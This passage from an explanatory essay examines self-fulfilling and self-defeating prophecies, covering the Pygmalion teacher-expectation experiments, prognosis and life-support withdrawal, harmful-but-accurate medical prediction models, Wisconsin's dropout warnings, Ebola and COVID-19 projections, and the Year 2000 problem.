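Merton's second example was schooling. Officials who thought Black children less able spent less on teaching them, then cited the small number of Black graduates and doctors as proof. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil. Yet Merton noted that Black Americans who finished high school were more likely than white ones to go on to college. He thought this was because only exceptionally determined Black pupils finished high school.

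If the officials' belief was only an excuse, as Biggs suspects, correcting it would have done little good. Merton expected little from campaigns to educate people out of prejudice, partly because many teachers were prejudiced too.

### The Pygmalion experiment

To show that a teacher's belief about a child fulfils itself, a researcher has to know how the child would have done if the teacher had believed something else. Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, the principal of a California elementary school, approached this problem in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) by giving teachers false information about pupils chosen at random. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* places their study after work on "experimenter effects", in which researchers unknowingly biased their results towards what they hoped to find.

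The children at one elementary school took an ordinary IQ test, which their teachers thought was a new test that could identify pupils about to make rapid progress. The researchers picked about a fifth of the children at random and told the teachers that these children were likely to "spurt". They tested all the children again at the end of the school year.

| Grade | Labelled children | IQ gain, labelled | IQ gain, others | Difference |
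|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

Most of the overall difference came from 19 children in the first two grades. In the other four grades, the labelled children gained only about one point more than their classmates.

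The psychologist Robert Thorndike thought the test was unreliable for young children. The youngest children's first scores were unexpectedly low and varied widely. Young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on how many questions they are willing to try, so a six-year-old whose teacher encourages them to attempt every question will probably get a higher score without having become more intelligent. The teachers also gave the final test themselves, so they could have coached the children they expected to do well.

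Some of the detailed results support Thorndike's doubts. On the reasoning part of the test, even the unlabelled children in the first two grades gained an average of 27 points. Labelled girls in those grades gained 40 points more than other girls, while labelled boys gained 11 points less than other boys. Rosenthal and Judy Evans repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in the Midwest and found no effect on total IQ. On the reasoning part, the labels now seemed to help boys and hold girls back, the reverse of the first result. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this in a footnote and accepted that their findings did not apply everywhere.

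### Why the experiments disagreed

Other researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments and found that labels raised IQ by only 0.11 standard deviations on average, or between one and two points on the usual scale. But the effect varied greatly with how long the teachers had known their pupils before seeing the labels.

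| Weeks teachers had known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | Approximate IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −1 |

Teachers who already knew a child had good reason to ignore a surprising label. In one experiment that began after months of teaching, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the labelled children to improve. That experiment could not show whether expectations affect pupils, because it had hardly changed the teachers' expectations.

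The pattern may also explain why the effect varied with age. Among experiments in which teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less, the effect was 0.31 in the first two grades and close to zero in grades three to six, but it rose to 0.25 in grade seven. Raudenbush suggests that by grade three a child has a reputation among the school's teachers, and loses it on moving to a new school for grade seven. If young children were simply easier to influence, the effect should not have risen again in grade seven.

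However, nobody randomly assigned the timing of the labels, and researchers who gave teachers the labels early also tended to work harder at making them convincing. In one study, the principal met each teacher to stress how important the false scores were. In another, the researcher also falsified the children's earlier grades. The experiments that gave labels early may therefore have found larger effects partly because their deception was better.

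Raudenbush also checked Thorndike's suggestion about coaching. In the experiments that started early, the labels had an effect of 0.34 when the people giving the final test knew which children had been labelled, and 0.21 when they did not. Coaching may therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

### What teachers really expect

These experiments used false labels, whereas teachers normally form expectations from pupils' work. In 2005 the psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research and concluded that teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because they are accurate. Self-fulfilling effects occur, but they are usually small and tend to fade rather than build up over the years. Jussim and Harber thought the effects might be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups, the people Merton was most concerned about.

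A teacher's prediction can be partly accurate and partly self-fulfilling. Suppose a teacher expects one pupil to score ten points more than another, and the pupil does. If the gap would have been nine points under a teacher with no expectations, the teacher correctly judged nine points of it and caused the other one by treating the pupils differently. Someone who sees only the final scores might credit the teacher with perfect foresight or blame the teacher for the whole gap.

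In a more recent American study, Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyungmin Kang (2020) compared teachers who disagreed about the same pupil. They used a national survey in which two teachers each said how far they expected a tenth-grade pupil to go in education. They estimated that raising a teacher's expectation that a pupil would complete college by 10% raised the pupil's actual chance by about 1.2%. For example, if a pupil had a 50% chance and the teacher's estimate rose from 50% to 55%, the pupil's chance would rise to about 50.6%. This estimate is reliable only if the teachers' disagreements are largely unrelated to the pupil's real prospects, but teachers could have good reason to disagree if, for example, the pupil works hard in only one of their classes.

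They also found that teachers were too optimistic on average, and that white teachers were more so about white pupils than about Black pupils. White teachers' expectations were therefore more accurate for Black pupils, but if optimism helps pupils succeed, those expectations also helped Black pupils less.

### Withdrawing life support

Predictions can matter much more in medicine. After a cardiac arrest, many patients whose hearts start beating again remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. If doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies. Anyone who later checks the doctors' accuracy will count the prediction as correct.

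Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, but ten of them would recover with continued care. Doctors don't know which ten, so if they withdraw life support from 80 patients, they will on average withdraw it from eight of the ten. Only two patients then recover, so the test appears to be right 98% of the time instead of 90%. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, the test appears to be perfect.

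In hospitals where doctors rarely withdraw life support, researchers can check whether patients predicted to recover poorly after cardiac arrest actually do. Maenia Scarpino and colleagues studied 346 patients in Italian intensive care units that did not withdraw it. Doctors ran several tests within a day of the arrest, including one that measures the brain's response to stimulation of a nerve in the wrist. No patient with the worst results on some of these tests recovered well, and withdrawal of life support cannot explain this.

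Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. If 3% of patients with a bad result could recover, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no recoveries among 100 of them. The findings also apply only to the tests that researchers have checked in this way, and doctors often also rely on their overall impression of a patient.

An American study suggests that early predictions cause some deaths. Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before withdrawing life support because of expected brain damage. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues (2016) found that doctors had withdrawn it sooner from a third of the patients who died in hospital. They compared these patients with similar ones who continued to receive care, and estimated that 26% would otherwise have survived, and that 16% would have done so with fairly good function. These estimates may be too high, because the doctors may have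 seen signs of severe damage that were missing from the records.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

Doctors increasingly use statistical models to make such predictions, and hospitals often judge a model by how well it separates patients who do well from those who do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can pass this test and still harm patients.

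In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital then restricts it to patients who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

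Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does nothing for the first group, of whom 60 survive for six months either way. In the second group, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
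| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. Before the change, both shares were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Using the model caused 20 more deaths, and the shares became 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, which raised the AUC to 0.71.

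In this example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive. That was correct while the hospital treated them, but only 20% survived once it stopped, so the forecast was self-defeating by the graded definition. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. The model's ranking of patients did fulfil itself, because those with the worse predicted survival fell even further behind.

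A hospital could notice the problem by checking calibration, which is whether 40% of the people given a 40% chance of survival do survive. But if it then updated the model with the new records, the model would predict 20% for fast-growing tumours. This prediction would be correct as long as the hospital withheld radiotherapy, so it would be a fixed point. The updated model would be well calibrated and have a higher AUC than the original, but 20 patients in every 200 would still die unnecessarily.

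Good calibration both before and after a hospital starts using a model is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model stays well calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only for people whom the treatment does not affect. In the example, the prediction of 40% could have stayed correct only if the hospital had kept treating these patients or if radiotherapy had not helped them.

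A model's measured accuracy can also fall because doctors use its predictions to prevent illness. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that reduces their heart attacks to 15. The total falls from 50 to 25, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56, because the two groups now have similar heart attack rates. If the hospital abandoned the model because of its lower score, heart attacks would rise again.

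The proofs simplify hospital practice by assuming that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into only two groups. But simulations with ordinary-sized treatment effects also produced harmful models whose AUC rose, so the problem does not depend on extreme cases. Doctors do sometimes use predictions this way. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, they use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

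American and European regulators recommend monitoring medical models after hospitals start using them, but their guidance focuses on predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors can use the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. This measures the model's effect on patients directly, although it is slower and more expensive than calculating an AUC from records the hospital already has.

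### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. According to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the estimate was a score from 0 to 100 based on attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results and background. The system also labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The department hoped that schools would prove the predictions wrong by helping pupils labelled high risk to graduate.

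*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked their risk well. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

These figures cannot show whether the labels helped, because high-risk pupils already had more problems than the others. Comparing similar pupils is also difficult. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a model normally gives the same prediction to people with the same recorded traits, so the data contain no examples of such people receiving different predictions. But the effect of a prediction can sometimes be measured if the model sorts people into a few categories, since people with almost identical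 traits can fall on either side of a boundary.

Wisconsin's labels had such a boundary. The system added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each pupil's score, and labelled the pupil high risk if the total was below 78.5. Pupils with totals of 78.4 and 78.6 had practically the same prospects, but the first was labelled high risk and the second moderate risk. If graduation rates jump at the boundary, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison of pupils just above and below a boundary a regression discontinuity design.

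| Change of label | Pupils near the boundary | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the results are also consistent with no effect, or even a small harmful one. Perdomo and colleagues included only districts that had looked at the scores at least once a year, so we cannot explain the results by saying that schools ignored the system altogether.

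The method measures the effect of a label, which is narrower than the effect of the whole system. If schools gave the same help to moderate-risk and high-risk pupils, the comparison would not show the effect of that help. It also reveals little about pupils far from the boundary, including those with the lowest scores, who may have needed help most.

Pupils graduated much more often than predicted. White pupils with a score of about 35 graduated around 80% of the time, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 60. The warnings may have caused some of this difference, but the 45-point gap for the white pupils is far larger than any effect in the confidence interval. Unless the warnings were much more effective for pupils with very low scores, the model probably underestimated pupils' chances of graduating to begin with. It also underestimated white pupils' chances by more, so a school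 that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

One possible reason for the weak results is that schools cannot tell from a label what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. A randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools elsewhere in the Midwest also had modest results. After a year, the systems had slightly reduced the number of pupils who were chronically absent but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

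The labels may also have discouraged some pupils or their teachers. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". If some teachers responded to a high-risk label with extra help and others with lower expectations, the estimate of 4.8 points would combine the two effects. The Pygmalion experiments suggest that the danger is greatest when teachers see a label before they know the pupil. Wisconsin's counsellors mainly used the scores to sort pupils who were about to enter high school, when their new teachers were least likely to know them.

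In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction stopped providing the scores while it considered other tools. Perdomo and colleagues doubt that schools needed individual predictions to decide where to send help. They built a model that used only information about schools and districts, and compared it with one that also used individual records. Of the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 68% graduated in the first model's group and 61% in the second's, so both models found pupils who could benefit from help. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. Wisconsin could therefore identify many of the pupils who needed help quite easily, but it had much less evidence about what help would keep them in school.

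## Epidemic projections for Ebola and COVID-19

Wisconsin's education officials hoped that schools would prove their dropout warnings wrong. Epidemic modellers who publish a projected death toll usually hope that people will prove it wrong too, and fairly small changes in behaviour can make a very large difference to the number of deaths.

The reproduction number is how many others each infected person infects on average. An outbreak with a reproduction number of 2.4 grows, but if everyone cuts their contacts by 60%, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. The table starts from 100 cases and ignores immunity, which slows an epidemic once many people have recovered.

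| Cut in contacts | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 634,000 |
| 10% | 2.16 | 221,000 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 619 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 66 |

If extra caution cuts transmission by 10%, the tenth round of infections will have almost two thirds fewer cases, because the reduction compounds every time the disease is passed on. A forecaster who overlooks that caution will overestimate the cases in the tenth round by a factor of nearly three.

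### Forecasts and conditional projections

Few modellers try to predict how cautious people will become. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the British inquiry into COVID-19 that nobody understands such changes well enough to quantify them. Modellers therefore often hold behaviour fixed and publish a conditional projection, such as "If nobody acts, 500,000 people will die." If people do act and far fewer die, the projection may still have been true, because it only described what would happen if nobody acted.

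Hallett (2025), the inquiry's chair, distinguishes in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* between forecasts, which estimate figures such as next week's cases, and scenarios, which explore what would happen under different policies. She found that ministers did not understand the difference. In autumn 2020 the British government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. Newspapers and some politicians then treated the scenarios as predictions and attacked the modellers when events did not match them.

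Conditional projections also make it harder to say how much difference publication made. The baseline is what would have happened without publication. This differs from what would have happened if nobody had acted, because people also react to the deaths they see around them.

Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if everyone behaved normally, and 100,000 if people reacted to the deaths but never saw a projection. Modellers publish the 500,000 figure, and 80,000 people die. The projection was self-defeating by the graded definition, but publishing it saved 20,000 lives, not 420,000, because people would have reacted to the deaths anyway. Only the 80,000 deaths can be counted, and the other two figures have to be estimated from models or comparisons.

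### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection for the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used a spreadsheet model in which infected people incubated the virus for about six days and could then infect others for another six. They divided patients into three groups: those in hospitals or treatment units, those at home with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. Patients in the first two groups each infected fewer than one other person on average, so the third group kept the epidemic growing.

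Meltzer and colleagues adjusted the model until it matched the cases reported up to late August. Cases were doubling about every 20 days. If this continued without more intervention or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 8,000 cases by the end of September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015.

They also thought that many cases were going unreported. To estimate how many, they compared the model's figure for hospital beds in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the actual number. Based on this comparison, they multiplied reported cases by 2.5, which raised the projection from 550,000 to about 1.4 million, or 14% of the two countries' population, as KFF's *Measuring the Impact of Ebola* pointed out. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* later found that reporting in Sierra Leone varied between districts and improved over time, so a single multiplier was a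 crude correction.

The same model also projected that the epidemic would almost end by 20 January if the share of patients in treatment units or safely isolated at home rose from 18% in August to 70% by late December. In a second scenario, new cases peaked at about 1,300 a day if the extra isolation began on 23 September, and at about 4,200 a day if it began a month later. If it began two months later, there were about 10,200 new cases a day by 20 January.

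The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The projection of 550,000 was about 19 times that number. It is a fairer comparison than the often-used figure of 1.4 million, which includes an allowance for unreported cases.

CDC's report clearly stated that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the planned measures took effect, and its director, Thomas Frieden, said he expected them to prevent the worst case. But the headline of International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* said that CDC had "predicted" 1.4 million cases. A blogger who followed the coverage noted in *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014) that most news stories led with the number and left the caveats until much further down.

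### Did the Ebola projection defeat itself?

President Barack Obama had already pledged $763 million and 3,000 troops when CDC published its projection, and the report mentions the American commitment. This weakens the obvious argument that the projection defeated itself by frightening governments into sending help. Officials may have seen the estimates earlier in private, however, so the projection could still have influenced the pledge. When CDC lowered its estimates in January 2015, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) credited treatment units, home care kits, safe burials and "significant behavioral change", but did not claim that the projection had caused them.

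The timing in Liberia is stronger evidence against the argument. According to *Use of Capture–Recapture to Estimate Underreporting of Ebola Virus Disease* (Gignoux, Idowu and colleagues, 2015), Liberia's outbreak peaked in September, and CDC published its projection in the last full week of that month. Since the virus takes about six days to cause symptoms, most people who fell ill in September had caught it before the projection appeared. Publication can hardly have caused the turning point, though it may have helped speed up the decline.

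Sierra Leone provides a rough comparison with Liberia. The same projection covered both countries, but *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* found no sign that Sierra Leone's epidemic was slowing by 21 December. If the projection alone had changed people's behaviour, it should have had some effect in both places. CDC attributed the difference to the outbreak having started a few weeks earlier in Liberia, which gave the country more time to put its measures in place.

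Stopping the epidemic also required less change than the huge projection might suggest. *Estimating the basic reproductive ratio for the Ebola outbreak* puts the reproduction number at 1.8 to 1.9 in Liberia and 1.4 to 1.5 in Sierra Leone. Growth would therefore stop if transmission fell by a little less than half in Liberia and by about a third in Sierra Leone. Families could achieve part of that reduction without outside help if they stopped washing the bodies of the dead.

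The projection would probably have been too high even if the response and people's behavior had not changed. Meltzer and colleagues had checked the model against new reports and found it accurate to within 9%, but only about two weeks ahead. They warned that it might be wiser to project no more than about three months, yet 20 January was almost five months after their last data. *Projected Treatment Capacity Needs in Sierra Leone*, which converted CDC's 70% target into a number of patients needing treatment, warned that its own model would probably overestimate the outbreak because it ignored differences in how many contacts people have. CDC's model made a similar simplification. An epidemic can slow when there are no new people left to infect within a family or village, even if most of the country has never been exposed.

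### Report 9

On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, led by Ferguson, published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. In the main scenario, where each case infected 2.4 others, the team projected that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no response at all, a condition it described as unlikely.

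Report 9 compared two strategies. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it, by isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and asking the over-70s to limit their contacts. The report projected that this would roughly halve deaths, but that patients would still need eight times as many intensive care beds as either country could provide in an emergency. Suppression meant pushing the reproduction number below 1 with much stricter measures, and repeating them when cases rose again. In versions of this scenario with the same reproduction number, projected deaths in Great Britain stayed below 100,000, and were much lower if the government used more measures and reimposed them sooner. Even if each case infected 2.6 others, the strictest measures kept projected deaths to about 12,000 when the government reimposed them early.

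The British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day Report 9 came out, and ordered a lockdown a week later. The report may not have changed the government's mind, because its main finding had reached ministers before it was published. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists* describes a 2 March paper in which the government's modelling committee warned of more than 500,000 deaths. Evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) includes a 15 March government briefing, which said that mitigation could halve deaths but would still leave critical care eight times over capacity.

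Ministers were also reacting to the epidemic itself. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. On 18 March the chief medical officer warned the prime minister that London's intensive care beds could be full in 15 days. He could calculate this without an elaborate model, because London had 800 beds with just over 100 COVID-19 patients in them, and if that number doubled every five days, it would reach 800 in 15 days.

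The modelling probably influenced policy, but its public release on 16 March mattered less than the private advice that came before it. The British government said on its web page for Report 9 that the work had ["informed policymaking in the UK and other countries"]. In the United States, President Donald Trump cited the figure of 2.2 million deaths on 29 March when he extended federal advice on social distancing. That shows the figure was useful for defending the policy, but it is weaker evidence that the figure caused the policy.

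Pulse reported that by June 2020 more than 40,000 people had died of COVID-19 in the UK, twice the number that the government's chief scientific adviser had called a "good outcome" in March. NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) gives a total of more than 235,000 by the end of 2023. The United States recorded over a million deaths. These totals make it hard to dismiss Report 9's figures for an epidemic with no response as absurd, but they cannot confirm or refute those figures, because both countries responded and later had vaccines.

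### Why people stayed at home

People might have stayed at home because of a projection, because they saw others dying, or because the government told them to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the effect of legal orders from other influences. They used mobile phone records to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses, and found that visits fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April.

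Goolsbee and Syverson found that the orders accounted for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points of this decline. Comparing visits before and after the orders would attribute most of the decline to them, because officials tended to issue orders when the virus was spreading, which was also when people were most afraid. To separate the two effects, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, were not. Visits collapsed on both sides of such borders.

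Two other findings suggest that fear kept customers away. Visits fell most at the busiest shops, where customers would meet the most people, and they recovered only slightly when governments lifted their orders. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* cites other American studies that also found little difference between places with and without legal restrictions. But Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though it could not rule out that the fall had begun before those policies.

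The border comparison may understate the effect of the orders. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that people may take a lockdown as a sign of how serious the outbreak is. If an order in Illinois also frightened people in Iowa, visits would fall on both sides of the border and the comparison would miss that effect.

A small change in contacts can also cause a larger change in infections. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites one study in which new cases had fallen by 30% one week after counties imposed lockdowns, and another in which they had fallen by 37% after 15 days. If each case infected 7% fewer people under an order, new cases would be about 20% lower after three rounds of infection, or roughly 15 days. That accounts for some of the difference between the studies. The rest may reflect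 contacts outside shops, or the fear that was rising when counties issued their orders.

Visible deaths seem to have mattered more than the orders. Even within the same commuting area, visits fell further in counties with more deaths. If the same relationship held for the whole country, rising deaths would account for about 30 percentage points of the fall, half of the total. Subtracting this and the 7 points for legal orders leaves about 23 points for everything else, including national news, employers' decisions and projections such as Report 9. This division is rough because the causes overlap. For instance, a projection can reduce visits by persuading a governor to issue an order.

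Deaths alone can stop an epidemic from following a no-response projection. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* models the share by which people cut back as

1 − e^(−φD)

where D is the number of deaths reported the day before and φ measures how strongly people react. Suppose 100 deaths a day would make people halve their contacts. Then about 126 deaths a day would make them cut contacts by 58%, enough to bring a reproduction number of 2.4 down to 1. But people die weeks after they are infected, so a public that waits for deaths reacts late, and many more will already have caught the virus. A projection can help by making people react sooner.

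Nobody has measured how much Report 9 did this. It appeared five days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and on the same day as the British government's advice, so researchers can't use the timing to separate its effect from theirs. Researchers could study local deaths and legal orders because they varied from county to county, but the projection reached the whole country at once. Researchers could instead compare similar areas where local newspapers covered the report more or less heavily, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with Swiss polls.

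### How many lives did lockdown save?

In *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) used daily deaths to estimate how many people had been infected each day, then estimated how far the reproduction number fell after each government measure. According to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), they concluded that measures in 11 European countries had saved about 3.1 million lives by 4 May 2020, including 470,000 in the UK.

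Adding the roughly 30,000 people who had died in the UK by then to the 470,000 gives 500,000, close to Report 9's 510,000. Both figures assume that people would have kept mixing as before if governments had done nothing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Because of this assumption, the 470,000 includes all the lives people saved by choosing to be careful.

The statistician Simon Wood raised a further objection in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020). The method let the reproduction number change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. It also assumed that each measure except full lockdown had the same effect in every country, and it gave more weight to a few large changes than to several small ones. If people had been cutting their contacts gradually through March, its estimates could easily show lockdown causing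 most of the fall in the reproduction number. When Wood let the number change smoothly, fatal infections in the UK appeared to have started falling before lockdown. In Sweden, which had no full lockdown, they started to fall only a day or two later than in the UK.

Wood's result also depends on a difficult inference. The time from infection to death varies by weeks, so it is hard to date a peak in infections to within a few days, and fitting a smooth curve can make a sudden drop look like a gradual decline that began days earlier. If infections did peak before the legal order, the order did not start the decline, but official advice could still have contributed, because the British government had been advising people to avoid contact since 16 March.

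The same disagreement affects the inquiry's best-known estimate. In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, almost half of those in the first wave. It also found that earlier and lighter restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the 23,000 figure came from Ferguson's team, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact.

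If infections double every five or six days, they multiply by between 2.2 and 2.6 in a week, so stopping their growth a week earlier could prevent more than half of the deaths. This explains why the estimate is so large, but the reasoning holds only if infections were growing that fast in the week after 16 March. If advice and fear had already slowed them, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), which Wood co-wrote, criticises a 2021 model for its built-in assumption that infections rose until lockdown. Any estimate that relies on such an assumption will probably be too high.

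An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) rejected the inquiry's figure, citing a review of studies that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. That average does not measure how much difference a week made in a country where infections were doubling every few days, but it is consistent with Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that legal orders often added little to what people were already doing.

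The Omicron variant later came closer to providing a test. In late 2021, modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine projected how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients in England would need without a new lockdown. Patients filled fewer beds than projected, and a lockdown cannot explain the shortfall because England did not impose one. Omicron caused milder illness than earlier variants, and many people may again have become more careful without being ordered to.

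## The Year 2000 computer problem and the ozone layer

Even when people bring an epidemic under control, researchers can compare the number of deaths with the projection. After some other warnings, people spend money or change what they make, and no disaster comes, so there is nothing to count. Either people averted a real danger, which makes the warning a self-defeating prophecy, or there was no danger and the warning was mistaken.

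A quiet outcome barely helps to show whether the danger was imaginary or was real and averted. Suppose an observer initially gives a danger a 50% chance of being real, and that action averts a real danger nine times in ten. In 100 such cases, 50 dangers are imaginary and all end quietly. The other 50 are real, and action averts 45 of them. Of the 95 quiet outcomes, 45 followed a real danger, so the observer's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

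A quiet outcome is much more informative if nobody acted. If only one in ten real dangers passes harmlessly when ignored, 5 of the 50 real dangers end quietly, along with the 50 imaginary ones, and the estimated chance that a danger was real, given a quiet outcome, falls to 9%.

Many people now remember the Year 2000 computer problem ("Y2K") as a false alarm and the effort to protect the ozone layer as a success. Researchers can compare the countries and firms that did little about Y2K with those that did more. They cannot make a similar comparison for the ozone layer because every country shares it, but the ozone case is still easier to judge.

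### Two-digit years

Early programmers stored years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965, to save scarce computer memory, and programmers kept doing this after the shortage ended. A child born in 1995 turned 5 in 2000, but a program using two-digit years would calculate the child's age by subtracting 95 from 0. The payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated such children as 95 years old and stopped their parents' family subsidy.

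Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, collected this and dozens of other examples. He had led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he had an interest in thinking that work worthwhile, but he had also seen many of the faults himself. Some appeared years early, as in 1992, when Mary Bandar, aged 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in Winona, in the United States, because her year of birth was recorded as "88".

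The Year 2000 bug could break many unrelated systems on the same night, whereas most bugs break one system at a time. Engineers worried especially about the chips embedded in equipment such as lifts, pipelines and power stations, because owners often did not know which chips kept track of the date. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. The United States spent about $100 billion on preparations. Estimates for the whole world run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas says they are not well supported by evidence.

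Official expectations had softened by December, when Government Executive (1999) reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations had helped set up, expected only a moderate impact. The actual impact was smaller. Eight hundred slot machines shut down at a Delaware racetrack, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a supposed 100-year film rental. The Pentagon lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, but the cause was a faulty Y2K repair.

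Few of the failures did lasting harm. The worst exception was in Sheffield, where hospital software miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, 150 women, most of them over 35, received wrong results, and staff did not notice for four months. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions.

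### Italy and the small firms

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on the Year 2000 problem was wasted. He had said much the same in newspapers before 2000, when few people agreed with him.

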